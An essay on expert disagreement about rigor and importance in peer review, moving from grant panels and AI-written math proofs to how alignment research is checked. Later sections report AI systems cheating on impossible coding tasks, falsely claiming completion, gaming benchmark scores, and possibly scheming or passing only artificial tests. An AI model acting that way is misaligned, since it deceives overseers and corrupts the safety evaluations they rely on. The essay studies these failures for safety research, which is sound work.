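In the first phase, reviewers had judged the applicants, and the correlation for impact was 0.46. They were rating the impact applicants had already had, with a curriculum vitae in front of them. Only about a third of the applications reached the second phase, and good applications are harder to tell apart once the weak ones are gone. The higher correlation therefore doesn't show that reviewers agree twice as well about impact as about methods.

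In one experiment, reviewers agreed less about rigor than about importance when a proposal's approach was weak. Schmaling and Gallo gave 605 experienced reviewers short mock summaries of a proposal's strengths and weaknesses. When the summary mentioned no weaknesses, 50.1% of reviewers gave the most common score for approach, and 46.6% gave the most common score for significance. When it described a weak approach, the figure for approach fell to 24.4%, while the figure for significance was 46.8%. These reviewers had all read the same description of the flaws, but they disagreed about how serious the flaws were. Reviewers' own scores were also inconsistent over time. Of those who read about the weak approach, 26 scored the summary again two weeks later, and the correlation between their first and second scores for approach was only 0.11. But the experiment didn't include a proposal of doubtful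 significance, and reviewers might have disagreed about that just as much.

Reviewers did not agree more about rigor than about importance at ACL or in the study by Kim and colleagues, which most directly tested the expectation that they would. That expectation seems to be untested in philosophy.

Perhaps reviewers don't judge rigor and importance separately. At ACL, the correlation between a reviewer's scores for soundness and excitement was 0.68. The organizers think this is because people don't find unsound work exciting, which is probably part of the reason. But a reviewer who is bored by a topic may also look harder for mistakes, as a two-boxer might with a paper in favor of one-boxing. If both scores come largely from one overall impression, reviewers will agree about equally on both, even if they would have agreed more on one than the other had they judged them separately.

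Discussion may also resolve disagreements about soundness more easily than disagreements about importance. A reviewer can point out an error that another has missed, but it is harder to get a bored reviewer interested in a paper. A conference could test this by recording soundness and importance scores before and after reviewers discuss a paper, and checking whether agreement about soundness improves more.

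### Why experts disagree about importance

Experts have different purposes, as decision theorists and engineers do with Newcomb's problem, and their fields teach them to look for different things. Lamont and Guetzkow studied how members of funding panels define originality. They published the details with Grégoire Mallard in *What Is Originality in the Humanities and the Social Sciences?* (2004) and listed the definitions among their main findings in *How quality is recognized by peer review panels* (2016). Panelists counted a proposal as original if it had a new approach, theory, method, topic or set of data, or promised new findings. Humanists and historians cared most about a new approach, while social scientists most often mentioned a new method. Many panelists also took originality as a sign of the applicant's integrity. A historian and a political scientist could both sincerely say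 they want original work and still rank the same two proposals in opposite orders.

Scientists in a single discipline can do this too. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five values that scientists share for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness, or how much new research a theory leads to. He thinks these don't settle the choice, because each is imprecise and they often conflict. For example, Copernicus's sun-centered system made no more accurate predictions than Ptolemy's earth-centered one. It needed less machinery to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, but it was no easier to calculate with, so astronomers could disagree about whether it was simpler. It also conflicted with the physics of the time.

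Two reviewers who agree on every score can still prefer different proposals because they value the criteria differently, without either making a mistake that the other could point out. Suppose they both give the first proposal 9 out of 10 for scope and 4 for simplicity, and the second 5 for scope and 9 for simplicity. A reviewer who gives scope 70% of the weight and simplicity 30% prefers the first proposal by 7.5 to 6.2. A reviewer with the opposite weights prefers the second by 7.8 to 5.5.

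Kuhn was writing about which theory to accept, but scope and fruitfulness are also reasons to think a result important. He believed science benefits from this kind of disagreement. If all scientists judged alike, they might drop a promising theory before anyone had developed it, or abandon an old one too soon. The organizers of ACL similarly doubt that high agreement about excitement would be desirable, since a field in which everybody is interested in the same thing may be stagnating.

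People who share purposes and weights still have to forecast what a piece of research will lead to. The Canadian reviewers agreed more about applicants' achievements (correlations of 0.50 for productivity and 0.46 for impact) than about their vision (0.35). NeurIPS reviewers also had difficulty forecasting, since their scores for accepted papers did not predict citations.

The sociologist Stephen Cole argued in *The Hierarchy of the Sciences?* (1983) that natural scientists agree no more than social scientists do about the importance of new work. He distinguished the core of a field, the small body of theory that its members accept and students learn from textbooks, from the research frontier, where people produce new work. Physicists have a much larger core than sociologists, but Cole found no systematic difference in agreement at the frontier. Some of his evidence came from an experiment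 he ran with Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon, in which new reviewers assessed 150 proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already evaluated, in solid-state physics, chemical dynamics and economics. Whether a proposal was judged worth funding depended heavily on which reviewers it got, in physics as much as in economics.

The reviewers were judging whole proposals, so they were not disagreeing only about importance. Still, if Cole is right, researchers in other fields also disagree about which current work matters, and philosophy is unusual in having such a small core. This is roughly van Inwagen's complaint.

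Judgments of importance also depend on background theory. A chemist who believes in phlogiston will want to know how much it weighs, while a chemist who doesn't will think weighing it is a waste of time, even if it's done carefully. In a low-consensus field, disagreement about which views are correct therefore leads to disagreement about which questions are important.

In a Twitter exchange with the philosopher Ben Levinstein, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that an online community he belongs to chose much better philosophical problems than academic philosophers did. He didn't want people to work on truthmakers (the things in the world that make statements true), mereology (how parts form wholes), or moral internalism (the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it). He also thought it very bad that most decision theorists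 take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein replied that he couldn't tell whether the criticism of metaphysics was fair, because he knew the work of only a few people in that field. If a professional philosopher can't judge the importance of work in a neighboring specialty, a funder probably can't either.

They could argue in more detail about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Bensinger thinks philosophers neglect it. He noted that a paper introducing them to it had 96 citations after ten years, while a paper from about the same time on whether wholes are prior to their parts had 808. Levinstein said that the philosophers he knew who had looked into it came away "kind of deflated". He thinks it amounts to ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which revises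 starting probabilities as evidence comes in, plus certainty that a computer could simulate the universe. He considers it a clever way to think about Bayesianism, but says it hardly helps with the old problem of why we are entitled to learn from experience.

They disagree about what the method is good for, but neither claims that the other got the mathematics wrong. Bensinger himself calls the method good but not perfect.

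Someone else asked Bensinger for a measure of success that mainstream philosophers would accept, arguing that without one he was only praising his own side. He answered that he was judging philosophers by the particular claims they make, and that if he had a short proof they were wrong, they would presumably have changed their minds already. This position is coherent, but it makes his judgment of philosophers' work depend on which answers he thinks are right, so people who don't accept those answers have no reason to share his priorities.

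### When rigor stands in for importance

Judges who can't agree on what is important may instead reward qualities that are easier to see. The economist George Akerlof argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that his profession rewards "hard" work, meaning work with precise models or measurements, and penalizes "soft" work. He thinks economists therefore neglect important questions that only soft work can address. One of his examples is the financial crisis of 2008, which few economists foresaw.

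Hardness differs from rigor. A mathematical model can be precise but rest on absurd assumptions, and a careful historical essay can support its claims well. Anyone can see that a paper contains a formal model, but deciding whether the model supports the conclusion takes much more work. This may explain how a profession could reward hardness so consistently even though its referees barely agree about individual papers.

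Preferring hard research to soft isn't necessarily a bias, though. Suppose a soft study has a 10% chance of correctly answering a large question, and the answer would be worth 10. A hard study has a 90% chance of correctly answering a small question, and that answer would be worth 2. The expected values are 1 and 1.8, so the small question is the better choice. Akerlof's complaint is justified only if economists give precision more weight than this kind of calculation justifies.

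Many economists seem to agree with him that something is wrong. Peter Andre and Armin Falk surveyed almost 10,000 of them for *What's Worth Knowing?* (2021). Most were dissatisfied with the topics and aims of current research, and on average wanted it to be more relevant to policy, more multidisciplinary and more disruptive. But their opinions about what is worth knowing varied enormously, so an editor who wanted to reward importance would have to choose whose idea of importance to use.

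Bensinger sees something similar in philosophy. He thinks David Lewis and Peter van Inwagen owe much of their reputation to views that colleagues considered obviously silly but found hard to refute, and that philosophers in effect measure a problem's importance by how hard it is to leave alone. Hannon and Nguyen treated Lewis's reputation as evidence that philosophers value understanding. His reputation is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

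Someone else in the discussion said that philosophers who want citations avoid premises that many of their colleagues reject. Philosophers of science, for instance, often do without the idea of causation because not everyone believes in it. This makes their arguments acceptable to more people, but the arguments then support fewer conclusions.

Something like this may also happen in grant review. Schmaling and Gallo cite earlier research in which NIH reviewers' overall impact scores correlated more strongly with their scores for approach (0.84) than with their scores for any of the other four criteria. In their own experiment, the correlations for approach and significance were nearly equal when the summary mentioned no weaknesses (0.66 and 0.65), but were 0.70 and 0.49 when the approach was weak. Reviewers may therefore weigh approach and significance about equally until they have a flaw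 to discuss.

At ACL, excitement was meant to decide which papers reached the main conference. But one extra point of average soundness multiplied a paper's odds of getting there, rather than being rejected, by 2.14, while an extra point of excitement multiplied them by only 1.03. The organizers found this counterintuitive and warn that the two scores are too closely correlated for the estimates to be reliable. The estimates also held the area chairs' recommendations constant, and the chairs may already have taken excitement into account.

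Some journals don't consider importance when deciding what to publish. *PLOS ONE*, founded in 2006, was the first large journal to review papers only for soundness. Its editors and reviewers check whether the authors did the work to a high technical standard, whether the data support the conclusions, and whether the paper meets ethical and reporting standards. They leave readers to judge each paper's importance. By 2013 the journal was publishing more than 30,000 papers a year.

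There is a good case for this policy. If importance depends on the reader's purpose and on what happens later, two or three referees cannot judge it well for everyone. When they reject a sound paper as uninteresting, the authors usually send it to another journal, where more referees have to read it. The policy also lets researchers publish replications and findings of no effect, which few editors would call exciting. Someone reviewing the evidence on a drug needs those results, because otherwise she sees only the trials that seemed to work.

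However, readers don't have time to assess 30,000 papers. They choose by citations, by the authors' names, or by what their colleagues mention, so a well-known author's dull paper may get more readers than an unknown author's good one. Reviewing only for soundness also doesn't help a funder with ten sound proposals and money for one, unless it is willing to draw lots. If the figures from ACL are typical, we shouldn't expect reviewers to agree more once they stop judging importance. Fewer authors will be unlucky at a soundness-only journal, mainly because it accepts more papers.

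### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians' reactions to a release by OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that experts can disagree about a result's importance even after a computer has checked the proof. Doubts about rigor therefore don't seem to be the only reason experts disagree about importance.

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. Some come with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, but reports disagree about how many. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) puts the number at 127 problems, while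 Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* mentions 300 results.

The checking matters because some of the other proofs were wrong. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after finding a sign error in one that affected the other two, and revised 14 more. The three were among those without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Even when Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians must still check that the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper, and then decide whether the theorem matters.

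Some of them had no doubt that it did. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, is that no zero of a certain function has a real part above one half. In one of its manuscripts, OpenAI claims to show that none has a real part above seven eighths. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" for this, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A researcher at Anthropic called the release the most significant moment in the history of mathematics.

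Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances mathematics, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. The rejection was only partly about importance, since the association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies and its statement also mentioned accusations of plagiarism. But other critics gave reasons that apply even if every proof is correct and honestly obtained. Peter Woit argues in the blog post *Slopocalypse* that mathematicians get credit for solving open problems only as a proxy for new understanding, which is what really matters. In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem about fluid flow, 28 Fields Medalists had warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry prematurely without producing new techniques, questions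 or understanding.

Kontorovich and these critics can agree about the theorem. None of the criticisms above implies that the Riemann hypothesis is a minor question, and mathematicians seem to agree about their most famous problems much as philosophers agree about the top few departments. The critics are asking how much this particular proof helps. A correct proof is enough for someone who wants to know where the zeros are, but someone who wants to understand the primes needs a proof that people can follow and use elsewhere. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that one mathematician tried to read the paper on a favorite problem of his and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

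People also judge another result differently depending on their purposes. It is a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, which computers do constantly. One commentator quoted by thezvi thought it might have more practical effect than anything else in the release. But the method is faster only for very large tables, and nobody had yet found a case where it saves time in practice. An engineer could therefore ignore it, while a theorist who studies the limits of computation could reasonably call it a landmark.

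Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who signed the letter and also sits on the group that advises OpenAI, says a problem's real importance is eventually measured by the new avenues it opens and the light its proof sheds on other problems. By that test, it is too early to say how important any of the 372 groups of results is. Their importance also depends partly on what mathematicians now do with the proofs, since a proof that nobody can follow is unlikely to shed light on other problems. OpenAI has promised to pay for a series of conferences to help mathematicians understand the results.

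## Which parts of alignment research have agreed checks

Once Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians no longer need to argue about whether its steps are valid. Alignment researchers rarely have a check that decisive, but they can check some of their work much better than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research into three types by how people can evaluate it.

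| Type | How people evaluate it | Examples elsewhere | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | They see whether an agreed metric improved | Predicting internet text more accurately | Making a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Physics, biology, mathematics | Testing whether a model trained to write insecure code misbehaves in other ways |
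| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Philosophy, futurism, some political debates | Proposing a way to supervise AI systems that nobody can build yet |

Number-go-up tasks are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria on which experts reliably agree. Normal science is fuzzier, because reviewers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. Carlsmith thinks scientists have still judged each other's work fairly well, because they can test ideas against new data and check the mathematics. As evidence, he points to their clear progress and broad consensus.

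This claim is about the long run, so it is compatible with low agreement among referees. Physics reviewers may reject the better of two proposals, and later experiments can still show who was right. But someone supervising AI researchers has to judge new work before anyone has run such experiments, when scientists agree least.

Alignment researchers who do experiments at least get results quickly. They can inspect and alter any part of a model and run the next test at computer speed, whereas neuroscientists have only limited access to a living brain.

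Conceptual research is research where neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Carlsmith defines it by the available checks, not by the skills it takes. By this definition, relativity counts as normal science even though it took a great conceptual breakthrough, because physicists could check the mathematics and test the predictions. Research can also change type. In 2018, researchers proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They had no good way to test the idea on the models of the time, but now they do.

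Adding mathematics doesn't always turn conceptual research into normal science. Suppose someone defines "agency" formally and proves a theorem about it. A computer could check the proof, but people would still have to think about whether the definition captures what they mean by agency. Carlsmith thinks much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to come from such definitions.

He is most worried about evaluating conceptual research, because people have a weak record of settling disagreements in philosophy and similar fields. He thinks philosophers often agree reasonably well on what counts as top-quality work, but still considers their remaining disagreement a reason for pessimism. He gives no evidence for the agreement he describes, and the evidence from rankings and referees is thin.

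Alignment researchers disagree about quality too. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky complaining that effective altruists have spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher. If the goal is an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, someone has to say who those experts are.

### Using experiments to improve judgment

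Carlsmith's hope is that AI agents will do a great deal of experimental alignment research, which people can check fairly well, and that some of it will teach people how to evaluate the rest. He suggests several experiments:

- One AI system argues for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, to see whether a judge who doesn't know the answer ends up with the true one.
- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data. Physicists who don't know string theory then try to reproduce the results with the model's help.
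- Researchers put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't see them, and test whether AI assistance helps.
- A model forecasts events that happened after its training data ends.

Researchers could also study how AI systems generalize, for example by training a model on easy physics problems and testing it on harder ones that people can still mark. The results would be evidence about how it will do on problems nobody can mark. Tools for reading a model's internal reasoning might show whether it is trying to give a good answer.

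Each of these experiments needs a case where somebody knows the answer. If a method of supervision works for string theory, people still have to judge whether it will work for an alignment strategy, and that judgment is conceptual. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy. There he would use narrower questions on which he thinks philosophers agree, such as whether an objection is forceful. This plan depends on agreement that nobody seems to have measured properly. A scheming AI system might also behave well in the experiments and badly afterwards, which is why he strongly emphasizes detecting scheming.

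Still, judging once whether a method carries over is easier than judging thousands of conceptual papers without any method. Carlsmith is also cautiously optimistic that people can build an AI system as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that they can't test. Even then, he says, somebody would have to combine the evidence into an argument that the system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

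### Checking that nothing is missing

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected in an online discussion of the essay that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual progress. He had recently looked up how long cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10 milliseconds.

He imagines how "Emma the Empirical Fundamentalist", who trusts only what she can test, would respond. She suspects that one measurement is wrong, so she repeats both experiments and gets the same two results. She tries other methods, and most of them give about 10 milliseconds, but the experiment that gave 1 millisecond still does whenever she repeats it. Eventually she decides that biology is messy and that measurements sometimes depend on the method.

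Wentworth thinks one of the experiments didn't measure what the researchers thought it did. Neurotransmitters seem to clear the gap between cells faster than the cells reabsorb them, but the researchers treated the two times as the same. They never stated this assumption and probably didn't notice they were making it. Repeating the experiment can't expose such a mistake, because someone first has to think of it. Wentworth expects that some of Carlsmith's examples of good experimental alignment research contain similar mistakes, although he can't say which. He concludes that rewarding an AI mainly for experimental results won't make it a good scientist unless it happens to pick up conceptual skill along the way.

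Carlsmith replied that he agrees about the thinking involved, but that his categories are about which checks are available. Once someone suggests that reabsorption takes longer than clearing the gap, scientists can probably test it, so the research counts as normal science, however much insight the suggestion took.

Wentworth disagreed, because a reviewer also has to know when there is nothing left to suggest. If he asks an AI system whether a paper is missing a key idea, he can usually check that an idea it names matters, but he can't check an answer that nothing is missing. He says language models already sometimes give his own theories a favorable review that doesn't mention a basic confusion. Trainers could reward a system for every valid criticism and still not know how many it had missed.

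This problem affects judgments of rigor in general. When two referees raise no objections to a paper, the paper may be sound, or both referees may have missed the same flaw.

Planting flaws in papers, as Carlsmith suggests, would give a rough idea of how much reviewers miss. Suppose 25 papers in 100 have a serious flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of planted flaws without raising false alarms. If they do equally well on real flaws, they will pass 10 flawed papers along with the 75 sound ones, so a paper that passes has about a 12% chance of being flawed (10 out of 85). But people can plant only the kinds of flaws they know about. If the real flaws are of unfamiliar kinds and reviewers catch just 20% of them, the chance is about 21% (20 out of 95), and the experiment with planted flaws would not have revealed this.

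Someone else in the discussion suggested a lower standard, saying it might be enough for an AI system to mention the important considerations it knows about, or not to miss many more than human researchers do. Wentworth replied that people would still only be hoping that the training had worked.

Carlsmith argued that AI companies will have a commercial reason to solve this problem, because they also face it when they ask a model for better designs and can't tell how many good ones it failed to suggest. Wentworth roughly agreed. But a company that overlooks a good design loses some efficiency, while a developer who overlooks a flaw in a safety assessment may release a dangerous system. Carlsmith similarly says in the essay that mistakes may do less harm in other fields.

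### A metric for alignment auditing

One way to get agreed checks is to turn more alignment research into tasks where researchers measure progress by a number they try to raise. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) proposes this for alignment auditing, the search for hidden goals and bad behavior in AI systems.

Marks thinks alignment researchers have no good way to tell whether a project is working, so they wait to see how colleagues receive their papers. A small group of thought leaders ends up deciding what the field works on, and they don't agree with each other. By contrast, people who design model architectures can check whether a new design predicts text more accurately.

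For his metric, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw, such as a secret goal. An AI agent then audits the model, and because the researchers planted the flaw, they know whether the agent has found it. They repeat the audit many times with and without a tool, such as one that searches the model's training data. A tool counts as progress if it raises the agent's success rate across a standard set of flawed models.

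Marks concedes that this standard set doesn't exist yet. When he wrote, only one high-quality model for open-ended audits existed, and he estimated that building it had taken 8 to 12 months of full-time work. He thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months. He also warns that researchers might develop tools that find planted flaws but miss natural ones, so he wants some tests to use flaws that arose by accident in real models.

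Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that "Numbers-Go-Up Science" is an oxymoron. He thinks great scientists introduce new concepts that nobody can score against the old ones. Before Darwin, listing the problems that evolution would solve would have been about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had chosen a number to improve after Galileo, they would have missed most of what came later.

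Ngo sees agreement on a metric as a danger, and thinks a bad metric is worse than none. He believes science works because scientists are accountable to the evidence rather than to their peers, and that trying to make science "more consensus-backed" makes it harder to disagree with existing frameworks. He thinks junior researchers ought to be unsure what to work on, because the field is confusing.

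Marks agreed about bad metrics, but said he was proposing a specific metric, not recommending metrics in general, and that Ngo hadn't explained what was wrong with it. He thought researchers can show that an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did in 1945 when they produced a far bigger explosion than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Another reader pointed out that scientists can do without consensus because they can usually check each other's predictions. If only a few leading researchers can judge alignment work, everyone else has to take their word for it, which is no better for independent thinking than a shared metric.

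Commenting on the metric itself, Fabien Roger said he expects most tools to find a given flaw either nearly always or almost never. He therefore thinks that building good test models provides most of the value, and that raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% matters much less than finding a tool that obviously helps. Marks agreed that building the test models is the hard part, but said that AI agents are needed to make the audits repeatable. Human auditors can't audit the same model again once they know what is wrong with it.

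Ryan Greenblatt's largest concern is that the test models won't resemble the misaligned systems he fears most. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so auditors can often expose them just by testing how they behave, which he doesn't expect to work on those systems. Researchers could therefore agree on every success rate and still disagree about whether the rates show who would catch a dangerous system. Wentworth's problem applies here too, since an experiment can give the same result every time without measuring what the researchers care about.

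The metric would still be useful, because researchers could argue once about the test models instead of separately about every tool. Ngo's objection is harder to answer. If the standard models all lack some kind of flaw that nobody has thought of yet, a researcher who starts to suspect it won't be able to use the metric to show the value of her work.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

Some alignment failures already have public benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten of these failures in small open models. The ten included sycophancy, deception, power seeking and revealing private information.

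Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a training method before seeing any results, and train a model with it for about 30 minutes. AI monitors rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each one, it calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

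share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The program combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalizes a method that scores poorly on any benchmark. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The program also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

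That comparison favors the agents, because they tried roughly 150 methods per failure and could learn from the results, whereas the people had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is.

The unseen benchmark partly answers Wentworth's worry. If the agents had only exploited quirks in the benchmarks they worked on, their gains would probably have disappeared on a new one. The agents' methods did fail to generalize when Chen and colleagues let the agents work on only one benchmark. But all the tests measured behavior in artificial situations, so a model that behaved well only in such situations could have passed them. The monitoring also has the limit Wentworth describes. Chen and colleagues found cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the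 hope of a luckier score, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, but this figure excludes any cheating they missed.

People also had to decide that these were the right ten failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), the version of the study on Anthropic's blog, says that fixes are judged by "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The version with the narrower title instead says "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations, rather than open-ended human judgment". The second wording is more accurate, because fallible humans specified the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues picked failures that are widely studied and that a deployed model could plausibly exhibit. They recommend that people keep choosing or building the benchmarks while agents search for methods.

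So the three authors judged which failures to target, guided by what other researchers had studied. That earlier research is some evidence that the failures matter, but researchers also tend to study what they can measure. Chen and colleagues chose this kind of work partly because it has benchmarks. They contrast it with problems such as getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is much harder to judge. They also consider it safer to automate than the harder problems, where Bowkis and colleagues fear undetected errors.

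Almost everyone would agree that it is bad for a model to lie or leak private data. But researchers could reasonably disagree about whether reducing these failures in a small model is progress toward aligning a far more capable one, and the study's scores don't settle that.

### What people in the field think is worth doing

Polls of people who work on or follow AI safety show how much they disagree about priorities. CaML, an organization that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, ran one such poll in 2026. A panel of 14 researchers rated 14 statements from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes on the same statements and one more.

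One statement was that additional work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than additional work on x-risks, such as human extinction. The panel's average was +1.2 and the readers' was −1.2. The panel's standard deviation was 3.2, about the same as if each panelist had picked one of the eleven answers at random.

They also rated whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide bad behavior from tools that examine a model's internal workings. 84% of the readers agreed, but the panel was divided, with an average rating of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6. People who expect such systems to succeed have less reason to invest in those tools.

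The panel doesn't represent alignment researchers in general. As one critic pointed out, about half of its members work mainly on animals, digital minds or extreme suffering, or are unusually focused on suffering. The questions were also vague. One reader commented on CaML's poll that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions, so some of the apparent disagreement may be about what the terms mean.

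A survey from February 2026 covered more of the field's leaders. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security published answers from 59 people due to attend. Their median estimate of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 was 25%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%. They also rated whether various problems should get fewer or more resources, on a scale from −2 (fewer) to +2 (more). The average was +0.78 for the danger that people use AI to seize power, with 43 of the 59 in favor of more resources, and −0.14 for the danger that misaligned AI systems seize power themselves.

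The responses behind that second average split according to when respondents expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected this by 2032 leaned toward spending more on misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned toward spending less, so some of their disagreement about importance seems to come from different forecasts. When asked to name up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% included technical safety research, but the rest may have thought it was important and already had enough.

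This sample is selective too. One critic estimated that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of the thinking about AI safety. He also noted that respondents could have taken the question about resources to mean either a bigger total or a different split of the same total.

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers for *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, so a larger poll of people who do the work is feasible. CaML and the summit's organizers asked about broad priorities, and people who disagree about those might still agree about particular pieces of research. A more useful poll would have alignment researchers score the same papers separately for rigor and importance. Respondents could also be given a list of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues chose, along with problems that have no benchmark, and pick which most need solving.

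## What happens when AI systems write to the standard

If a poll like that found alignment researchers in close agreement about which papers are rigorous, an AI developer could use their scores as a reward to train a system to write papers. The scores might be good evidence of rigor in papers that people write, but much poorer evidence of it in papers from a system trained to earn high scores.

### Errors that survive review

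Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen in alignment research. In the plan they examine, each generation of AI agents helps people find out how to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment. If the assessed risk of scheming is low enough, the developer releases the new agents, which then help assess their successors.

Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with no intention of sabotage will produce convincing research with serious errors that nobody notices, and that the developer will release a misaligned system believing it is safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The agents could sabotage the research, or nobody could find a way to align the next generation, in which case the developer would at least know it had failed.

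Bowkis and colleagues borrow the distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks, while deciding what a paper implies is fuzzy. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Hardly anyone could write down rules for recognizing a bus in a photograph, but people get it right, so they can teach a system to do it. The dangerous tasks are the fuzzy ones on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these tasks hard to supervise.

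Experts can agree about a task like this and all be mistaken. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through a substance called the aether, though they had no evidence for it. They abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists usually correct such mistakes because they keep testing their ideas, but alignment researchers might discover their mistakes only when a misaligned system is already in use.

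Two hard-to-supervise judgments matter most for a safety assessment. One is whether a measurement reveals anything about alignment. Researchers have to use substitutes for real-world outcomes, such as honesty tests or experiments on models with planted flaws, so someone has to judge how much a good result shows about the system they care about. Wentworth's neurotransmitter researchers got this kind of judgment wrong.

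The other is how to combine evidence from studies that could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming, but all rely on one theory of why models behave as they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of scheming starts at 30%, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would bring the chance below one in 100,000. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that the papers would then have come out favorably anyway. The chance of scheming is then about 4%, and no number of further papers based on that theory will lower it much.

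People make both kinds of mistake without any help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find when AI agents do the research:

- Training rewards agents for work that human judges approve, so the errors that remain are mostly ones those judges don't catch.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. One might save a test for scheming under the name "scheming_test.py", which would let the model taking the test know what it is for.
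- Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are more likely than people to make the same mistake in many papers.
- Agents produce far more research. An assessment can then rest on more papers, with more hidden connections between them, and reviewers have less time for each.
- Some of the arguments may be ones that people can't follow at all.

These are mainly arguments about the future. For evidence from current models, Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers caught and reported this behavior, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. Nobody can list the errors that reviewers are missing now. But the first reason doesn't depend on speculation about superhuman agents, and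 it applies to any standard based on reviewers' approval.

### Approval before and after training

Human authors also write to please referees, but they see only a few reports on each paper, while training can adjust an AI system after each of a very large number of verdicts. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this could affect a standard of rigor.

Suppose two reviewers check papers that can have visible faults, hidden faults or both. Each reviewer independently has an 80% chance of noticing a visible fault, and neither ever notices a hidden one. For simplicity, a paper's conclusion is true if the paper has no faults and false otherwise. Of 100 papers, 50 have a visible fault, and 25 of these also have a hidden one, because careless authors tend to make both kinds of mistake. Only 5 of the other 50 have a hidden fault. A developer then trains a system on the reviewers'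 verdicts until it writes papers with no visible faults but as many hidden ones as before.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a visible fault | 50 | 0 |
| Papers with a hidden fault | 30 | 30 |
| Papers on which the reviewers agree | 84 | 100 |
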